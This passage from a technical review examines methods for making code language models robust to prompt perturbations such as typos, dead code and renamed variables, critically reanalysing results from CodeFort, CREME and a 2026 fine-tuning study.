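$$L_{\text{masked}}(\tilde{x}) = -\sum_{i \notin M} \log p(\tilde{x}_i \mid \tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_{i-1})$$

B and Y remain in the text that the model reads. When it predicts the X at position 2, for example, its input already includes A and B. The model is therefore trained to continue correctly after a typo without being trained to produce one. The mask also covers harmless changes such as synonyms, but the model loses little from this.

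CodeFort also changes how perturbed examples enter training. Plain data augmentation replaces a quarter of the original examples with perturbed copies. Batch augmentation keeps all the originals and adds perturbed copies of a quarter of them, so each copy appears in the same training step as its original. Perturbed copies then make up 20% of the data (0.25/1.25).

### Pairing the predictions

The masked loss encourages the right continuation after a perturbation, but it does not directly compare the model's behaviour on the two versions. Adversarial logits pairing adds that comparison. (Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.) It penalises differences between the model's predictions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

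$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Here *P*(*t*) is the probability that the next token is *t* after the perturbed text, and *Q*(*t*) is its probability after the original text. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% after the original text but 50% each after the perturbed text. The divergence is then 0.51.

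This method comes from image classification, where a model makes one prediction per image. A code model makes one for every token, and an insertion shifts all the later predictions. CodeFort therefore pairs only the unchanged tokens. In the example, D follows A C in the original and A B X in the perturbed copy, so the penalty compares the prediction at position 2 of the original with the one at position 3 of the copy. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a related loss that needs no alignment because it averages the predictions over the whole response, but averaging discards information about where the predictions differ.

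The last component, name dropout, is meant to reduce the model's reliance on particular variable and function names. It hides 10% of these names from the model's attention and penalises any resulting change in the model's predictions for the unchanged tokens. CodeFort does this for both the original and the perturbed code, then adds the penalty to the masked loss and the pairing loss with equal weight.

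### Training and testing

The researchers fine-tuned three Python versions of CodeGen, with 350 million, 2 billion and 6 billion parameters. They took the training data from The Stack, a large collection of permissively licensed source code that CodeGen had not been trained on. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model on clean code and on code with plain data augmentation.

The smallest model was trained on more than 100 times as many examples as the largest. It had about 266,000 updates with 512 examples each, while the largest had 5,000 updates with 256 examples each, or about 1.3 million examples. Differences between the models may therefore reflect their training as well as their size.

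The tests used ReCode's versions of HumanEval and MBPP, which together have 1,138 problems. For perturbations to code syntax and format, the prompt included half a solution. The researchers generated ten versions of each problem for each kind of perturbation. The robust pass rate for a class of perturbations combines the results for every kind in that class, which makes it a severe test.

These are the results for the largest model:

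| | Original model | Clean fine-tuning | Plain augmentation | Full CodeFort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust: description | 12.83 | 20.21 | 20.51 | 23.13 |
| Robust: function name | 14.36 | 22.18 | 21.88 | 22.53 |
| Robust: code syntax | 2.20 | 2.58 | 27.66 | 27.70 |
| Robust: code format | 25.47 | 35.80 | 42.18 | 44.87 |
| Robust: average | 13.71 | 20.19 | 28.06 | 29.56 |
| Clean: average | 44.34 | 47.27 | 45.30 | 45.54 |

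The average robust pass rate rose by 15.9 points, of which 6.5 came from clean fine-tuning, another 7.9 from plain augmentation, and only the last 1.5 from CodeFort's masking, batch augmentation and pairing losses. The headline result in *CodeFort*, an increase from 14.79 to 21.74 averaged over the three models, uses clean fine-tuning as its baseline, so it excludes the gain from ordinary training.

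In this model, the special losses did not help with code syntax, but they beat plain augmentation by 2.6 points on descriptions and 2.7 points on code format. For the 2-billion-parameter model, they raised the average by just 0.25 points, and plain augmentation did significantly better on syntax. The smallest model gained 1.9 points. A developer could get most of CodeFort's benefit just by mixing perturbed files into the training data.

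The risk that models would learn to write typos and dead code also turned out to be limited, at least when a quarter of the training examples were perturbed. If plain augmentation had taught these habits, models trained with it should have scored clearly lower on clean prompts than those trained with the full method. But the largest model scored 45.30 with plain augmentation and 45.54 with the full method, and the mid-sized model scored slightly higher with plain augmentation.

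Both methods lowered the largest model's accuracy on clean prompts compared with clean fine-tuning. The full method lowered the average from 47.27 to 45.54. On prompts without a half-written solution, it lowered the score from 40.07 to 37.91, or about 25 of the 1,138 problems, which is still above the original model's 35.96. The smallest model's average clean score rose from 23.67 to 24.69, perhaps because it was trained for much longer.

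### Dead code and empty lines

Two-thirds of the largest model's average gain over clean fine-tuning comes from code syntax perturbations, and most of the rest comes from code format perturbations. Within those two classes, the gains are concentrated in very few kinds of perturbation. The table gives the robust pass rates for some of the 21 kinds tested.

| Perturbation | Clean fine-tuning | Full CodeFort |
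|---|---|---|
| Dead code inserted | 3.32 | 41.16 |
| Dead code inserted at the end | 14.39 | 55.15 |
| Empty lines inserted | 39.74 | 48.58 |
| Synonyms in the description | 22.11 | 25.06 |
| Description translated and back | 38.91 | 37.45 |
| Letter case changed in function name | 27.03 | 26.84 |
| `for` loop changed to `while`, or the reverse | 50.35 | 50.81 |
| Variable given a random name | 37.07 | 36.03 |

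Only the first four rows have gains larger than about one point. Of the other 17 kinds, ten became slightly worse and seven slightly better.

One MBPP problem shows how dead code misled the model that had only clean fine-tuning. The task is to check whether all the numbers in a list are different. The half-written solution compared the length of the list with the number of distinct values, and the perturbation added two useless lines:

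```python
if len(data) == len(set(data)):
    if False:
        return True
```

The model continued with `return False`, as if the inserted `return True` already handled lists of distinct numbers. The CodeFort model wrote a working `return True` for those lists, then `return False` for the others.

The improvement is real, but it applies to prompts that contain existing code. Someone who types only a description and a function name would see much smaller gains, 2.9 and 0.35 points in the first two classes. Almost all of the gain on descriptions comes from synonyms. The description tests included no typos, although typos were one of the researchers' reasons for masking tokens.

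### Why names barely improved

CodeFort's training data included programs with variables renamed consistently throughout, the kind of example that could have helped the AlgoLisp models. CodeFort's name dropout also targets variables and functions. Yet the largest model did no better on renamed variables than it did after clean fine-tuning. Across ReCode's three methods of renaming variables, its scores changed by −1.1 to +0.2 points.

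For two of the three methods, there was little lost accuracy to recover. The model with clean fine-tuning already scored about 49% on these perturbed programs, compared with 54% on unperturbed half-written programs. Ordinary source files use so many different names that a model has to learn to follow them, whereas AlgoLisp programs use only a few variables.

Random names left much more room for improvement, since that model scored only 37% on them. Perhaps the remaining problem is that random names remove useful information, such as the hint a variable named `total` gives about what a half-finished program is doing. Renaming a variable consistently teaches the model to copy the new name, but it can't restore the information in the original name.

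The score on perturbed function names also rose very little, from 22.18 to 22.53. The researchers suggest that their training data had too few perturbed function names. The relative drop from the clean score shrank more noticeably, from 44.6% to 40.6%, but about three of those four points come from the lower clean score. As an example of progress on function names, the paper gives a problem that the largest model solved after `remove_dirty_chars` was changed to `remOve_dIrty_cHarS`, although the model's overall score on changes of letter case fell slightly.

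Even a large gain in this class would not have shown that the model no longer relied on descriptive names. ReCode's perturbations usually keep much of the name's meaning, and the tests did not include a neutral name such as `func` or a misleading one.

### Testing the components

The researchers tested the components separately on the 350-million-parameter model. In one set of experiments, they varied the loss for answer-preserving perturbations and kept plain augmentation for answer-changing ones.

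| Training | Average robust pass rate |
|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 7.52 |
| Clean fine-tuning + sequence-level contrastive learning | 7.79 |
| Plain augmentation | 10.64 |
| Masked augmentation | 11.10 |
| Masked augmentation, 20% perturbed | 10.48 |
| Masked batch augmentation | 11.01 |
| Masked batch augmentation + logits pairing | 11.48 |
| The same + sequence-level contrastive learning | 11.51 |

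Masking added 0.46 points to plain augmentation. Batch augmentation added 0.53 points over masked augmentation with the same 20% share of perturbed examples, and logits pairing added another 0.47. The gain from pairing came almost entirely from code syntax perturbations, which include dead code.

In the other set of experiments, the researchers varied the loss for answer-changing perturbations. Name dropout raised the average from 10.75 to 10.94 but lowered the score on function names from 8.56 to 8.37. Hiding random tokens instead of names gave slightly lower averages of 10.80 and 10.61, depending on how many were hidden.

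Half a point is about six of the 1,138 problems, and the paper reports no repeated training runs, so the individual contributions are uncertain. The combined method scored 12.51, better than any of these partial versions, so the components may be more useful together. But this is weak evidence about the larger models, since the combined method barely beat plain augmentation at 2 billion parameters.

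Sequence-level contrastive learning made almost no difference. This method averages a model's internal representation over a whole piece of code, then trains the model to make the averages for the original and perturbed versions more similar and those for unrelated code less similar. Earlier researchers had used it successfully on models that classify or translate code. A model could plausibly use such an average to decide what a program does, but writing code depends on a separate prediction for each token, and individual predictions can go wrong even when the average stays the same.

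The researchers also tried two finer-grained versions but included neither in the final method. One matched the model's representations at individual unchanged tokens and lowered the average from 11.48 to 11.18 in one experiment and from 10.80 to 10.42 in another. The other grouped the representations of each variable or function name. It raised the score by 0.12 points when combined with masked batch augmentation but lowered it slightly when combined with name dropout.

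### No search and no held-out perturbations

Despite the name "adversarial logits pairing", CodeFort trains on randomly perturbed data and never searches for perturbations that defeat the model.

The researchers rejected adversarial training because it takes too much computation. CodeAttack, an attack on code models, runs the model at least once per input token, so attacking one example of 4,096 tokens, the length they assume, would take at least 4,096 runs. The largest model's training included about 320,000 perturbed examples, and attacking each once would have taken at least 1.3 billion runs. CodeFort instead processes the clean and perturbed versions together for a quarter of the examples, which takes twice as much memory as plain augmentation for those examples.

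The tests did not include an attack either, and a search could well find worse perturbations than the random ones CodeFort used. Earlier work on logits pairing gives a reason to try one. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an image classifier trained with the original method and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, concluded that the method may give some real robustness, especially when combined with adversarial training, but much less than originally claimed.

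The larger limitation is that the training and test perturbations both come from ReCode, so the models had already trained on the kinds of alteration used to test them, though not on the test problems. ReCode's dead code consists of a useless `if` condition, `for` loop or `while` loop. A model could learn to recognise these patterns and still be misled by an unused helper function or a leftover debugging statement. The large gain on dead code therefore shows that the model learned to handle ReCode's version of it. The researchers expect their models to do well on other coding benchmarks because The Stack contains real programs, but they did not test the models on other benchmarks or perturbations.

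Fine-tuning on clean code alone still raised the largest model's robust pass rates by 7.4 points for descriptions, 7.8 for function names and 10.3 for code format. More practice with real code made the model better at handling changes it had not been trained on, with the major exception of dead code.

### Is dead code still a problem?

CodeGen dates from 2022, and no later study appears to have applied CodeFort's losses to a newer model. Other models shared the weakness, however. The researchers also tested StarCoder and WizardCoder, two code models from 2023, without further training. Under syntax perturbations, StarCoder's pass rate fell from 59% to 4% and WizardCoder's from 61% to 10%.

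More recent results suggest that stronger models cope much better with confusing code. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) used five methods to make programs hard to read, including renaming variables and adding branches that could never run, and then had models translate the programs into Python. GPT-4.1's average pass rate fell from 92.9% to 90.0%, while Qwen3-Coder-30B's, an open model, rose from 88.3% to 90.5%. The pass rate of CodeLlama-7B, from 2023, fell from 57.1% to 48.9%.

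Dead code is easier to handle in translation than in completion. A model translating code is given the whole program and can translate a useless branch without recognizing that it is useless. In the completion example about distinct numbers, the model had to ignore the dead line to work out what was missing. The results therefore don't prove that recent models would pass ReCode's syntax tests, but they make it unlikely that those models would start with a score near 3%.

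### Pairing during pretraining

CodeFort pairs clean and altered code during fine-tuning, whereas Paul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ObscuraCoder*, did so while training models from scratch. They collected about 55 million pairs of ordinary and obfuscated code in seven programming languages. The obfuscated versions replaced many names with labels such as `VAR_0` and `FUNC_0`, and the models learned to translate in both directions. At each of four model sizes, the researchers also trained a standard model on the same total amount of text, 272 billion tokens.

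Training a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the pairs raised its ReCode score from 26.2% to 36.0% for syntax, from 14.7% to 20.1% for function names, and from 34.7% to 45.3% for format. These scores are not comparable with CodeFort's because Paul and colleagues evidently combined ReCode's results differently.

The gain on format is especially interesting because the obfuscation targeted names, so format may have been close to a held-out perturbation. But the model also got much better at unperturbed problems in five languages, where its pass rate rose 41%, from 16.7% to 23.6%. The three ReCode scores rose by 31 to 37%. This comparison is rough because the unperturbed problems cover more languages, but it suggests that the model became more capable without becoming less sensitive to perturbations.

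*SemRep* (2026) also trains a model on code transformations that preserve a program's behaviour, but for editing existing code. Its consistency under perturbations like ReCode's was 6.7% better than the strongest baseline's. Consistency is the share of problems whose result stays the same after the perturbation, so problems the model fails both times also count as consistent. SemRep also had the highest pass rate on the perturbed problems, which makes the result more convincing.

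Some format problems may not require perturbed training data. A tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, can divide the same code differently when its spacing changes. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) compares 7-billion-parameter models that use a tokenizer with models trained partly or wholly on raw bytes, the basic units in which computers store text. Format perturbations severely reduced the tokenizer model's scores, while the other models' scores stayed stable or improved. CodeFort's gain on empty lines may therefore come from compensating for a weakness in tokenization.

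### Editing one layer

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose another alternative, CREME, in *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing*. It changes only a small part of the model and needs just one prompt and a perturbed version of it.

A language model processes its input through a series of layers, and each layer passes on a set of numbers called hidden states. CREME runs the perturbed prompt through the model repeatedly. Each time, it replaces the hidden states at one layer with those from the original prompt, then checks how many of the generated programs pass the tests. The layer where this swap helps most becomes the target for editing. CREME adjusts one weight matrix in that layer, in up to 20 steps, to minimise

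$$L = \text{MSE}(h_{\text{perturbed}}, h_{\text{original}}) + 0.1 \cdot \text{MSE}(h_{\text{original, new}}, h_{\text{original}})$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between two sets of hidden states. The first term pulls the perturbed prompt's hidden states towards those of the original prompt, much as logits pairing does with predictions. The second discourages changes to how the model processes the original prompt.

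Liu and colleagues tested this on CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In their main comparison, one perturbation combined missing letters with typing errors and the other removed prepositions. Averaged over both models, both benchmarks and both perturbations, the pass rate was 69% on the original prompts and 23% on the perturbed ones. CREME raised the pass rate on perturbed prompts to 37%, and a method that trains small additional modules to align the hidden states raised it to 34%. The comparison did not include CodeFort.

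These figures exaggerate how much typical typos matter, because the researchers kept only prompts whose pass rate fell by at least 30 percentage points when perturbed. This selection may also inflate the gains, because the models generate programs partly at random. Some prompts probably qualified by bad luck and would have scored better on a second attempt with the same prompt.

The choice of layer also matters less than the method's design suggests. In the experiments that tested its components, CREME recovered 37% of the lost performance on average, while editing a randomly chosen middle layer still recovered 30%.

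CREME changed average pass@1 on clean prompts by less than one point, whereas CodeFort's largest model lost 1.7 points relative to clean fine-tuning. But a CREME edit is far more limited. Each edit targets one kind of perturbation, and Liu and colleagues tested it only on other prompts with the same kind. Across 20 kinds, the edits recovered an average of 30% of the lost performance, but only 16% when the perturbation rephrased a whole sentence. The researchers did not test whether an edit for typing errors helps with rephrased sentences, or whether one model can hold edits for several kinds of perturbation at once.

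## Fine-tuning 198 models on perturbed instructions

About two-fifths of the robustness gain in CodeFort's largest model came from clean fine-tuning. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 198 small models in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* and found that clean fine-tuning accounted for a much larger share. It raised the average pass rate on perturbed prompts from 6.2% to 26.3%. Fine-tuning on perturbed data raised it to 26.8%, and the extra half point disappears when one of the five models they tested is excluded.

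### Nine perturbations and 33 training sets

The five models are StarCoder in two sizes, CodeGen, DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama. They date from 2022 to 2024 and have between 1 and 7 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues ran CodeLlama at both 16-bit and 32-bit numerical precision, so the results cover six configurations.

The training data consisted of 30,087 programming instructions with answers, more than half of them in Python. It is an open version of the kind of data used for WizardCoder. The researchers altered the instructions with nine of ReCode's perturbations:

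| Level | Perturbations |
|---|---|
| Character | Typing errors; swapped letters; changed letter case |
| Word | Inserted synonyms; substituted synonyms; changed word endings |
| Sentence | Translation into another language and back; past tense; future tense |

The answers stayed the same, and the researchers did not search for alterations that defeat a particular model.

Every perturbation was meant to preserve the meaning of the task description, but the paper's own example may not. The original description asks whether a list contains any two numbers closer together than a threshold. The altered one asks the model to check that "any two numbers are closer together than the given threshold", which could mean every pair must be closer than the threshold.

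Each configuration had 33 training sets. One was clean, and thirteen varied the kind of perturbation, with one set for each of the nine methods, one for each level, and one that mixed everything. Fifteen varied the share of perturbed examples, and four varied the amount of data.

The clean set is a better control than the one Mouselinos and colleagues used. It is as large as the main perturbed sets, and most models made two passes through their training set, which takes about 3,800 updates. In the earlier study, one pass took about 14 updates.

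The training method differed between models. For StarCoder 1B and DeepSeek-Coder, the researchers adjusted all the weights. For the others, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. They also trained CodeLlama for five passes over the data instead of two, at 50 times the learning rate.

The tests used 161 problems from HumanEval and 427 from MBPP, but the paper reports scores only for HumanEval. The scores on perturbed prompts are ordinary pass rates, not worst-case rates like ReCode's.

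### Separating the two effects

The table gives pass@1 on HumanEval. The perturbed training data and the perturbed prompts both appear to be the mixture of all nine methods.

| Model | Clean prompts: before | Clean fine-tuning | Perturbed fine-tuning | Perturbed prompts: before | Clean fine-tuning | Perturbed fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 1B | 15.3 | 21.3 | 20.2 | 3.0 | 17.9 | 17.7 |
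| StarCoder 3B | 20.2 | 25.3 | 24.3 | 3.1 | 23.6 | 23.8 |
| CodeGen 2B | 14.3 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 4.7 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| CodeLlama 7B, 32-bit | 28.7 | 35.4 | 33.0 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 29.3 |
| CodeLlama 7B, 16-bit | 28.6 | 37.9 | 37.5 | 3.1 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 49.4 | 51.5 | 50.0 | 20.2 | 45.2 | 42.4 |
| Average | 26.1 | 30.9 | 29.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 26.8 |

On perturbed prompts, models fine-tuned on perturbed data scored an average of 20.6 points higher than the original models. Fine-tuning on clean data alone produced 20.1 points, or 97%, of that gain. Perturbing the training data added the other 0.5 points, equivalent to less than one of the 161 problems, and lowered the score on clean prompts by 1.0 point.

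Even the half-point gain depends on CodeLlama, which gained 3.9 points at 32-bit precision and 1.7 at 16-bit. The other four models lost an average of 0.6 points. The overall average also counts CodeLlama twice, once for each precision. Averaging its two results first reduces the gain across the five models to 0.1 points.

CodeLlama may have benefited because the researchers trained it intensively. Five passes at a high learning rate could make a model depend on the exact style of the clean instructions, and varied wording would counteract this. After clean fine-tuning, CodeLlama did lose more of its score to perturbations than any other model, with relative drops of 28% at 32-bit precision and 17% at 16-bit. This explanation is untested, because the researchers did not train CodeLlama for less time or the other models for longer.

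The two CodeLlama runs also show how uncertain the differences are. After clean fine-tuning on the same data, the 16-bit version solved 31.3% of perturbed problems and the 32-bit version 25.4%. This 5.9-point gap is larger than the gain from perturbations in either version. Liu and colleagues report only minor variation across training runs with five random seeds. Either numerical precision mattered more than the perturbations, or the results vary more than that check suggested.

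DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest of the models, did worse on all three measures after training on perturbed data than after clean fine-tuning. Its score fell from 45.2% to 42.4% on perturbed prompts and from 51.5% to 50.0% on clean prompts, and its relative drop rose from 12.2% to 15.2%. The paper describes its robustness gains as smaller than those of the other models, which is true only in comparison with the original model.

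### Why the original models collapsed

Before fine-tuning, the models solved an average of 26.1% of clean problems but only 6.2% of perturbed ones. The relative drop averaged 78% across the six configurations, which is surprisingly large for such mild changes. StarCoder 1B fell from 15.3% to 2.3% under character-level perturbations, 2.9% under word-level ones and 3.4% under sentence-level ones. Some sentence-level descriptions differ from the originals only in tense, which should hardly confuse a model.

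Wang and colleagues had tested the same version of CodeGen on the same nine kinds of perturbation in 2022. Its clean score was almost identical, at 14.0% compared with 14.3% in the 2026 experiment. Even by the stricter robust pass rate, its relative drop ranged from −4% to 43% depending on the kind of perturbation, compared with 67% in the 2026 experiment.

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, also tested this model on HumanEval and reported a drop of at most 9% under any of the nine kinds. Those figures are less dependable because they mix baselines, so that the same score of 12% appears as a drop of 59% in one row and 13% in another. But neither earlier result suggests that rewording alone would make CodeGen lose two-thirds of its score.

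The prompt format may explain more. The 2026 experiment builds on SafeCoder, a method for training models to write secure code. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafeCoder together with a test procedure. In that procedure, an original model receives only the beginning of a program, including the docstring, and continues it. A fine-tuned model receives an instruction to create a function for the described problem, followed by the same beginning, so it receives the description twice.

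Liu and colleagues do not print their full prompts, but they probably kept this procedure, since their scores on clean prompts are mostly close to those of He and colleagues. For example, clean fine-tuning raised StarCoder 1B from 15.3% to 21.3% in the later study and from 14.9% to 20.4% in the earlier one.

A difference in format can't be the whole explanation, because the original models did well enough on clean prompts in the same format. But it could have made a flaw in the perturbed prompts more damaging. If the perturbation process disturbed the indentation or line breaks, a model that could only continue the damaged text would be affected more than one that also had a separate instruction. Or the process may have altered only one of the two copies of the description, leaving the fine-tuned models with an intact copy. Both are conjecture, but several results point to a problem of this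 kind.

CodeGen's scores are the clearest example. Clean fine-tuning did not improve its score on clean prompts, which went from 14.3% to 13.8%. LoRA at a low learning rate may have changed the model very little. Yet its score on perturbed prompts tripled, from 4.7% to 14.3%. A new prompt format would explain this more easily than a newly learned tolerance for typos.

The researchers also checked some of CodeGen's programs with Pylint, a tool that looks for errors and poor style in Python code. In what appears to be a sample from the perturbed HumanEval prompts, it found eight syntax errors in the original model's programs and none in the fine-tuned models' programs. A model that misreads a description would usually write a valid program for the wrong task, so the syntax errors suggest that the output was malformed or cut off, although the sample was small.

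Layout can affect these models. Liu and colleagues (2025) gave CodeLlama half-finished programs and replaced the indentation spaces with tabs. Its score rose from 18.9% to 56.1%, though the change did not alter the programs' meaning.

DeepSeek-Coder had the smallest collapse, a relative drop of 59%. It may already have been trained on instructions. Its starting score of 49.4% is far above the 33.5% that Kim and colleagues measured for the 1.3-billion-parameter base model.

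Fine-tuning on 30,000 instructions teaches a model to respond to an instruction with code, so some of the gain on perturbed prompts probably comes from familiarity with that format. Researchers could measure how much by giving the original models the instruction template or testing the fine-tuned models without it. Until someone does, the 20-point gain from clean fine-tuning is weak evidence that ordinary training makes models robust to rewording. The comparison between clean and perturbed fine-tuning is more reliable because both groups of models presumably received prompts in the same format.

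### How relative drop can mislead

Training on perturbed data looks clearly worthwhile when measured by relative drop, which averaged 78.2% for the original models, 12.8% after clean fine-tuning and 8.2% after perturbed fine-tuning. The drop after perturbed fine-tuning is more than a third smaller than after clean fine-tuning, but the score on perturbed prompts is only half a point higher.

The average gap between clean and perturbed scores was 4.6 points after clean fine-tuning and 3.1 after perturbed fine-tuning. Of that 1.5-point reduction, 1.0 came from lower scores on clean prompts and only 0.5 from higher scores on perturbed ones.

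The effect is easiest to see in a version of StarCoder 1B whose training instructions all contained typing errors. Its relative drop on prompts with typing errors was

$$\frac{18.5 - 16.8}{18.5} = 9.2\%$$

For the version with clean fine-tuning, it was

$$\frac{21.3 - 17.5}{21.3} = 17.8\%$$

The model fine-tuned on clean prompts solved more problems than the model fine-tuned on prompts with typos, both when the test prompts contained typos (17.5% compared with 16.8%) and when they didn't (21.3% compared with 18.5%). It is therefore the better choice in either case, even though the model trained on typos appears to be about twice as robust.

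The table gives StarCoder 1B's results for all three character-level perturbations, with the relative drop in brackets.

| Test prompts | Clean fine-tuning | Trained on typing errors | Trained on swapped letters | Trained on letter case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 21.3 | 18.5 | 18.6 | 19.6 |
| Typing errors | 17.5 (17.8) | 16.8 (9.2) | 15.4 (17.2) | 17.3 (11.7) |
| Swapped letters | 18.7 (12.2) | 17.9 (3.2) | 16.8 (9.7) | 18.1 (7.7) |
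| Letter case | 14.8 (30.5) | 16.0 (13.5) | 16.3 (12.4) | 16.3 (16.8) |

Fine-tuning on clean instructions produced the best scores on typing errors and swapped letters. The model trained on swapped letters was the worst of the four at handling them. Perturbed training helped only with changes in letter case, where it raised the score by 1.2 to 1.5 points.

Two models in the bottom row solved the same share of problems with changed letter case, 16.3%. The model trained on letter case looks less robust, with a drop of 16.8% compared with 12.4% for the model trained on swapped letters, solely because it did better on clean prompts.

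Liu and colleagues consider training on letter case the most useful of the three because its scores were high and stable across all the tests. They suggest it makes a model rely less on memorised tokens and more on meaning. However, its average score on the three kinds of altered prompt was only slightly higher than that of clean fine-tuning (17.2% compared with 17.0%).

The metric also behaves oddly for CodeGen, which solved 14.7% of perturbed problems and 14.2% of clean ones after perturbed fine-tuning, so its relative drop was negative. The authors treat this as a sign of weak robustness because they want the value to be as close to zero as possible. That makes sense if the goal is consistency, but a difference of half a percentage point on 161 problems is too small to call inconsistent.

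The 2026 paper does print the absolute scores as well, but its claims about robustness rest mainly on the relative drop.

### Training at one level and testing at another

Training with one level of perturbation and testing with another shows whether robustness carries over to perturbations not used in training. The paper gives these results in full only for StarCoder 1B. Each cell shows pass@1 on HumanEval, with the relative drop in brackets.

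| Test prompts | Before | Clean fine-tuning | Character-level training | Word-level training | Sentence-level training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.3 | 21.3 | 17.9 | 17.1 | 20.7 | 20.2 |
| Character | 2.3 (85.0) | 14.3 (32.9) | 15.6 (12.9) | 14.5 (15.2) | 15.2 (26.6) | 16.6 (17.8) |
| Word | 2.9 (81.1) | 18.4 (13.6) | 15.2 (15.1) | 16.5 (3.5) | 17.6 (15.0) | 18.5 (8.4) |
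| Sentence | 3.4 (77.8) | 18.9 (11.3) | 16.6 (7.3) | 16.8 (1.8) | 20.0 (3.4) | 19.2 (5.0) |
| Mixed | 3.0 (80.4) | 17.9 (16.0) | 14.5 (19.0) | 15.0 (12.3) | 17.5 (15.5) | 17.7 (12.4) |

Six of these results involve training at one level and testing at another. The model solved more problems than it did with clean fine-tuning in only two of the six. Both were tests on character-level perturbations, where sentence-level training added 0.9 points and word-level training added 0.2. The other four showed losses of 0.8 to 3.2 points, and the average over all six was a loss of 1.2 points.

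The relative drops suggest the opposite conclusion, since they shrank in four of the six cases. For example, word-level training had the smallest drop of all on sentence-level prompts, 1.8%, but the model solved 16.8% of those problems, compared with 18.9% after clean fine-tuning.

Training and testing at the same level was not reliably better. It gained 1.3 points at the character level and 1.1 at the sentence level, but lost 1.9 at the word level. Ill-fitting synonyms may explain the word-level loss. A model fine-tuned only on instructions that contain them may learn to rely less on exact wording, which would hurt it on any prompt where the wording matters. Word-level training did produce the lowest score on clean prompts.

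Mixed training was the safest choice. It beat clean fine-tuning by 2.3 points on character-level prompts, 0.1 on word-level prompts and 0.3 on sentence-level prompts. But the training mixture contained all three levels, so none was held out. On the mixed test, the same model scored 0.2 points below the cleanly fine-tuned one.

Most of these differences are too small to interpret individually. If the mixed test draws evenly on the three levels, a model's score on it should be close to the average of its scores at those levels. The fine-tuned models' scores differ from that average by 0.1 to 1.3 points, which gives a rough idea of how much the choice of altered prompts can affect a score. The large losses from character- and word-level training are harder to attribute to that choice.

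He et al. found a similar limit in their work on security. Training that covered 25 kinds of flaw made models much less likely to produce insecure code, but when they tested four models on kinds of flaw absent from training, only one improved by more than about a point.

### The share of perturbed data

The main perturbed sets contained only altered instructions, which may be one reason the models fine-tuned on them did worse on clean prompts. The researchers therefore also mixed clean and perturbed examples, with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each mix perturbed. They drew three random samples at each percentage.

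The paper recommends perturbing 50 to 70% of the examples. In this range, the score on clean prompts fell by less than 5 points compared with clean fine-tuning, and the relative drop shrank by up to 20 points. With less than 30% perturbed data, the gains were weaker. The paper is inconsistent about shares of 90% or more. In one place it reports that robustness kept improving while accuracy fell, and in another that the gains had levelled off.

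The evidence for a specific range is weak. The improvement of up to 20 points comes from CodeLlama at a perturbed share of 70%, and CodeLlama at 32-bit precision had the most room to improve because it had the largest relative drop after clean fine-tuning. CodeGen's results barely changed above 50%. The study found no steady relationship between the perturbed share and robustness, and the paper acknowledges that the results depended on which perturbations each random sample contained. The study also judged the balance partly by relative drop, so a share could look better because it lowered the clean score. A loss of up to 5 points in that score would outweigh most of the study's gains on perturbed prompts.

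In the assembly experiments, by contrast, altering a quarter of the descriptions already produced most of the benefit for the pretrained models. The best share to alter probably depends on the model and on how much the perturbations obscure the task.

### The amount of training data

In their last experiment, the researchers varied the number of training examples from a quarter to three times the original 30,087. They perturbed 60% of the examples, which they describe as the share that had worked best, although they had tested 50% and 70% but not 60%.

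Smaller training sets lowered scores on clean prompts by 15 to 25% and increased relative drops by 20 to 40%. Doubling the data reduced the relative drop by an average of 25 to 35% in four of the six configurations, with little change in the clean score. Tripling the data brought no further benefit except for CodeGen, and sometimes lowered the scores slightly.

These figures are percentage changes in a percentage, which makes them sound larger than they are. StarCoder 1B's relative drop shrank by 27.4% when the data doubled. If it started near the 12.4% measured in the main experiment, it would have ended near 9%. A model that solves about 20% of clean problems would gain about 0.7 points from that change, or one extra HumanEval problem.

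The experiment also has no control trained on the same amount of clean data. The original data contained only 30,087 examples, so a doubled set must reuse many of the same tasks and answers with different perturbations. Because the number of passes is fixed, doubling the set also doubles the number of updates. The benefit could come from more varied perturbations, as the authors believe, or just from longer training. A model trained on the clean examples for twice as long would help distinguish the two.

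The paper attributes the lack of further gains to dilution, since a larger set contains a smaller proportion of informative perturbations. Repetition is another possible explanation, because a model that sees the same answers many times has less to learn from each one.

### Judging the conclusion

Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on perturbed data significantly improves robustness, usually reducing the relative drop by 4 to 6 points compared with clean fine-tuning, while lowering performance on clean prompts by 1 to 3 points. The average improvement in relative drop is within the 4-to-6-point range. But a user cares about how many programs are correct, and by that measure the trade is poor, because perturbed training lowered performance on clean prompts by an average of 1.0 point and raised it on perturbed ones by only 0.5. It would increase the total number of correct programs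 only if more than about 65% of prompts were as heavily altered as those in the test.

The trade-off is better for CodeLlama. Perturbed training would raise the 16-bit version's overall score if about a fifth of prompts were perturbed, and the 32-bit version's if nearly two-fifths were. It would lower the overall scores of StarCoder 1B and DeepSeek-Coder at any proportion, because it lowered their scores on both kinds of prompt. The claim that perturbed training consistently improves robustness compared with clean fine-tuning is wrong even when robustness is measured by relative drop, because DeepSeek-Coder's relative drop increased.

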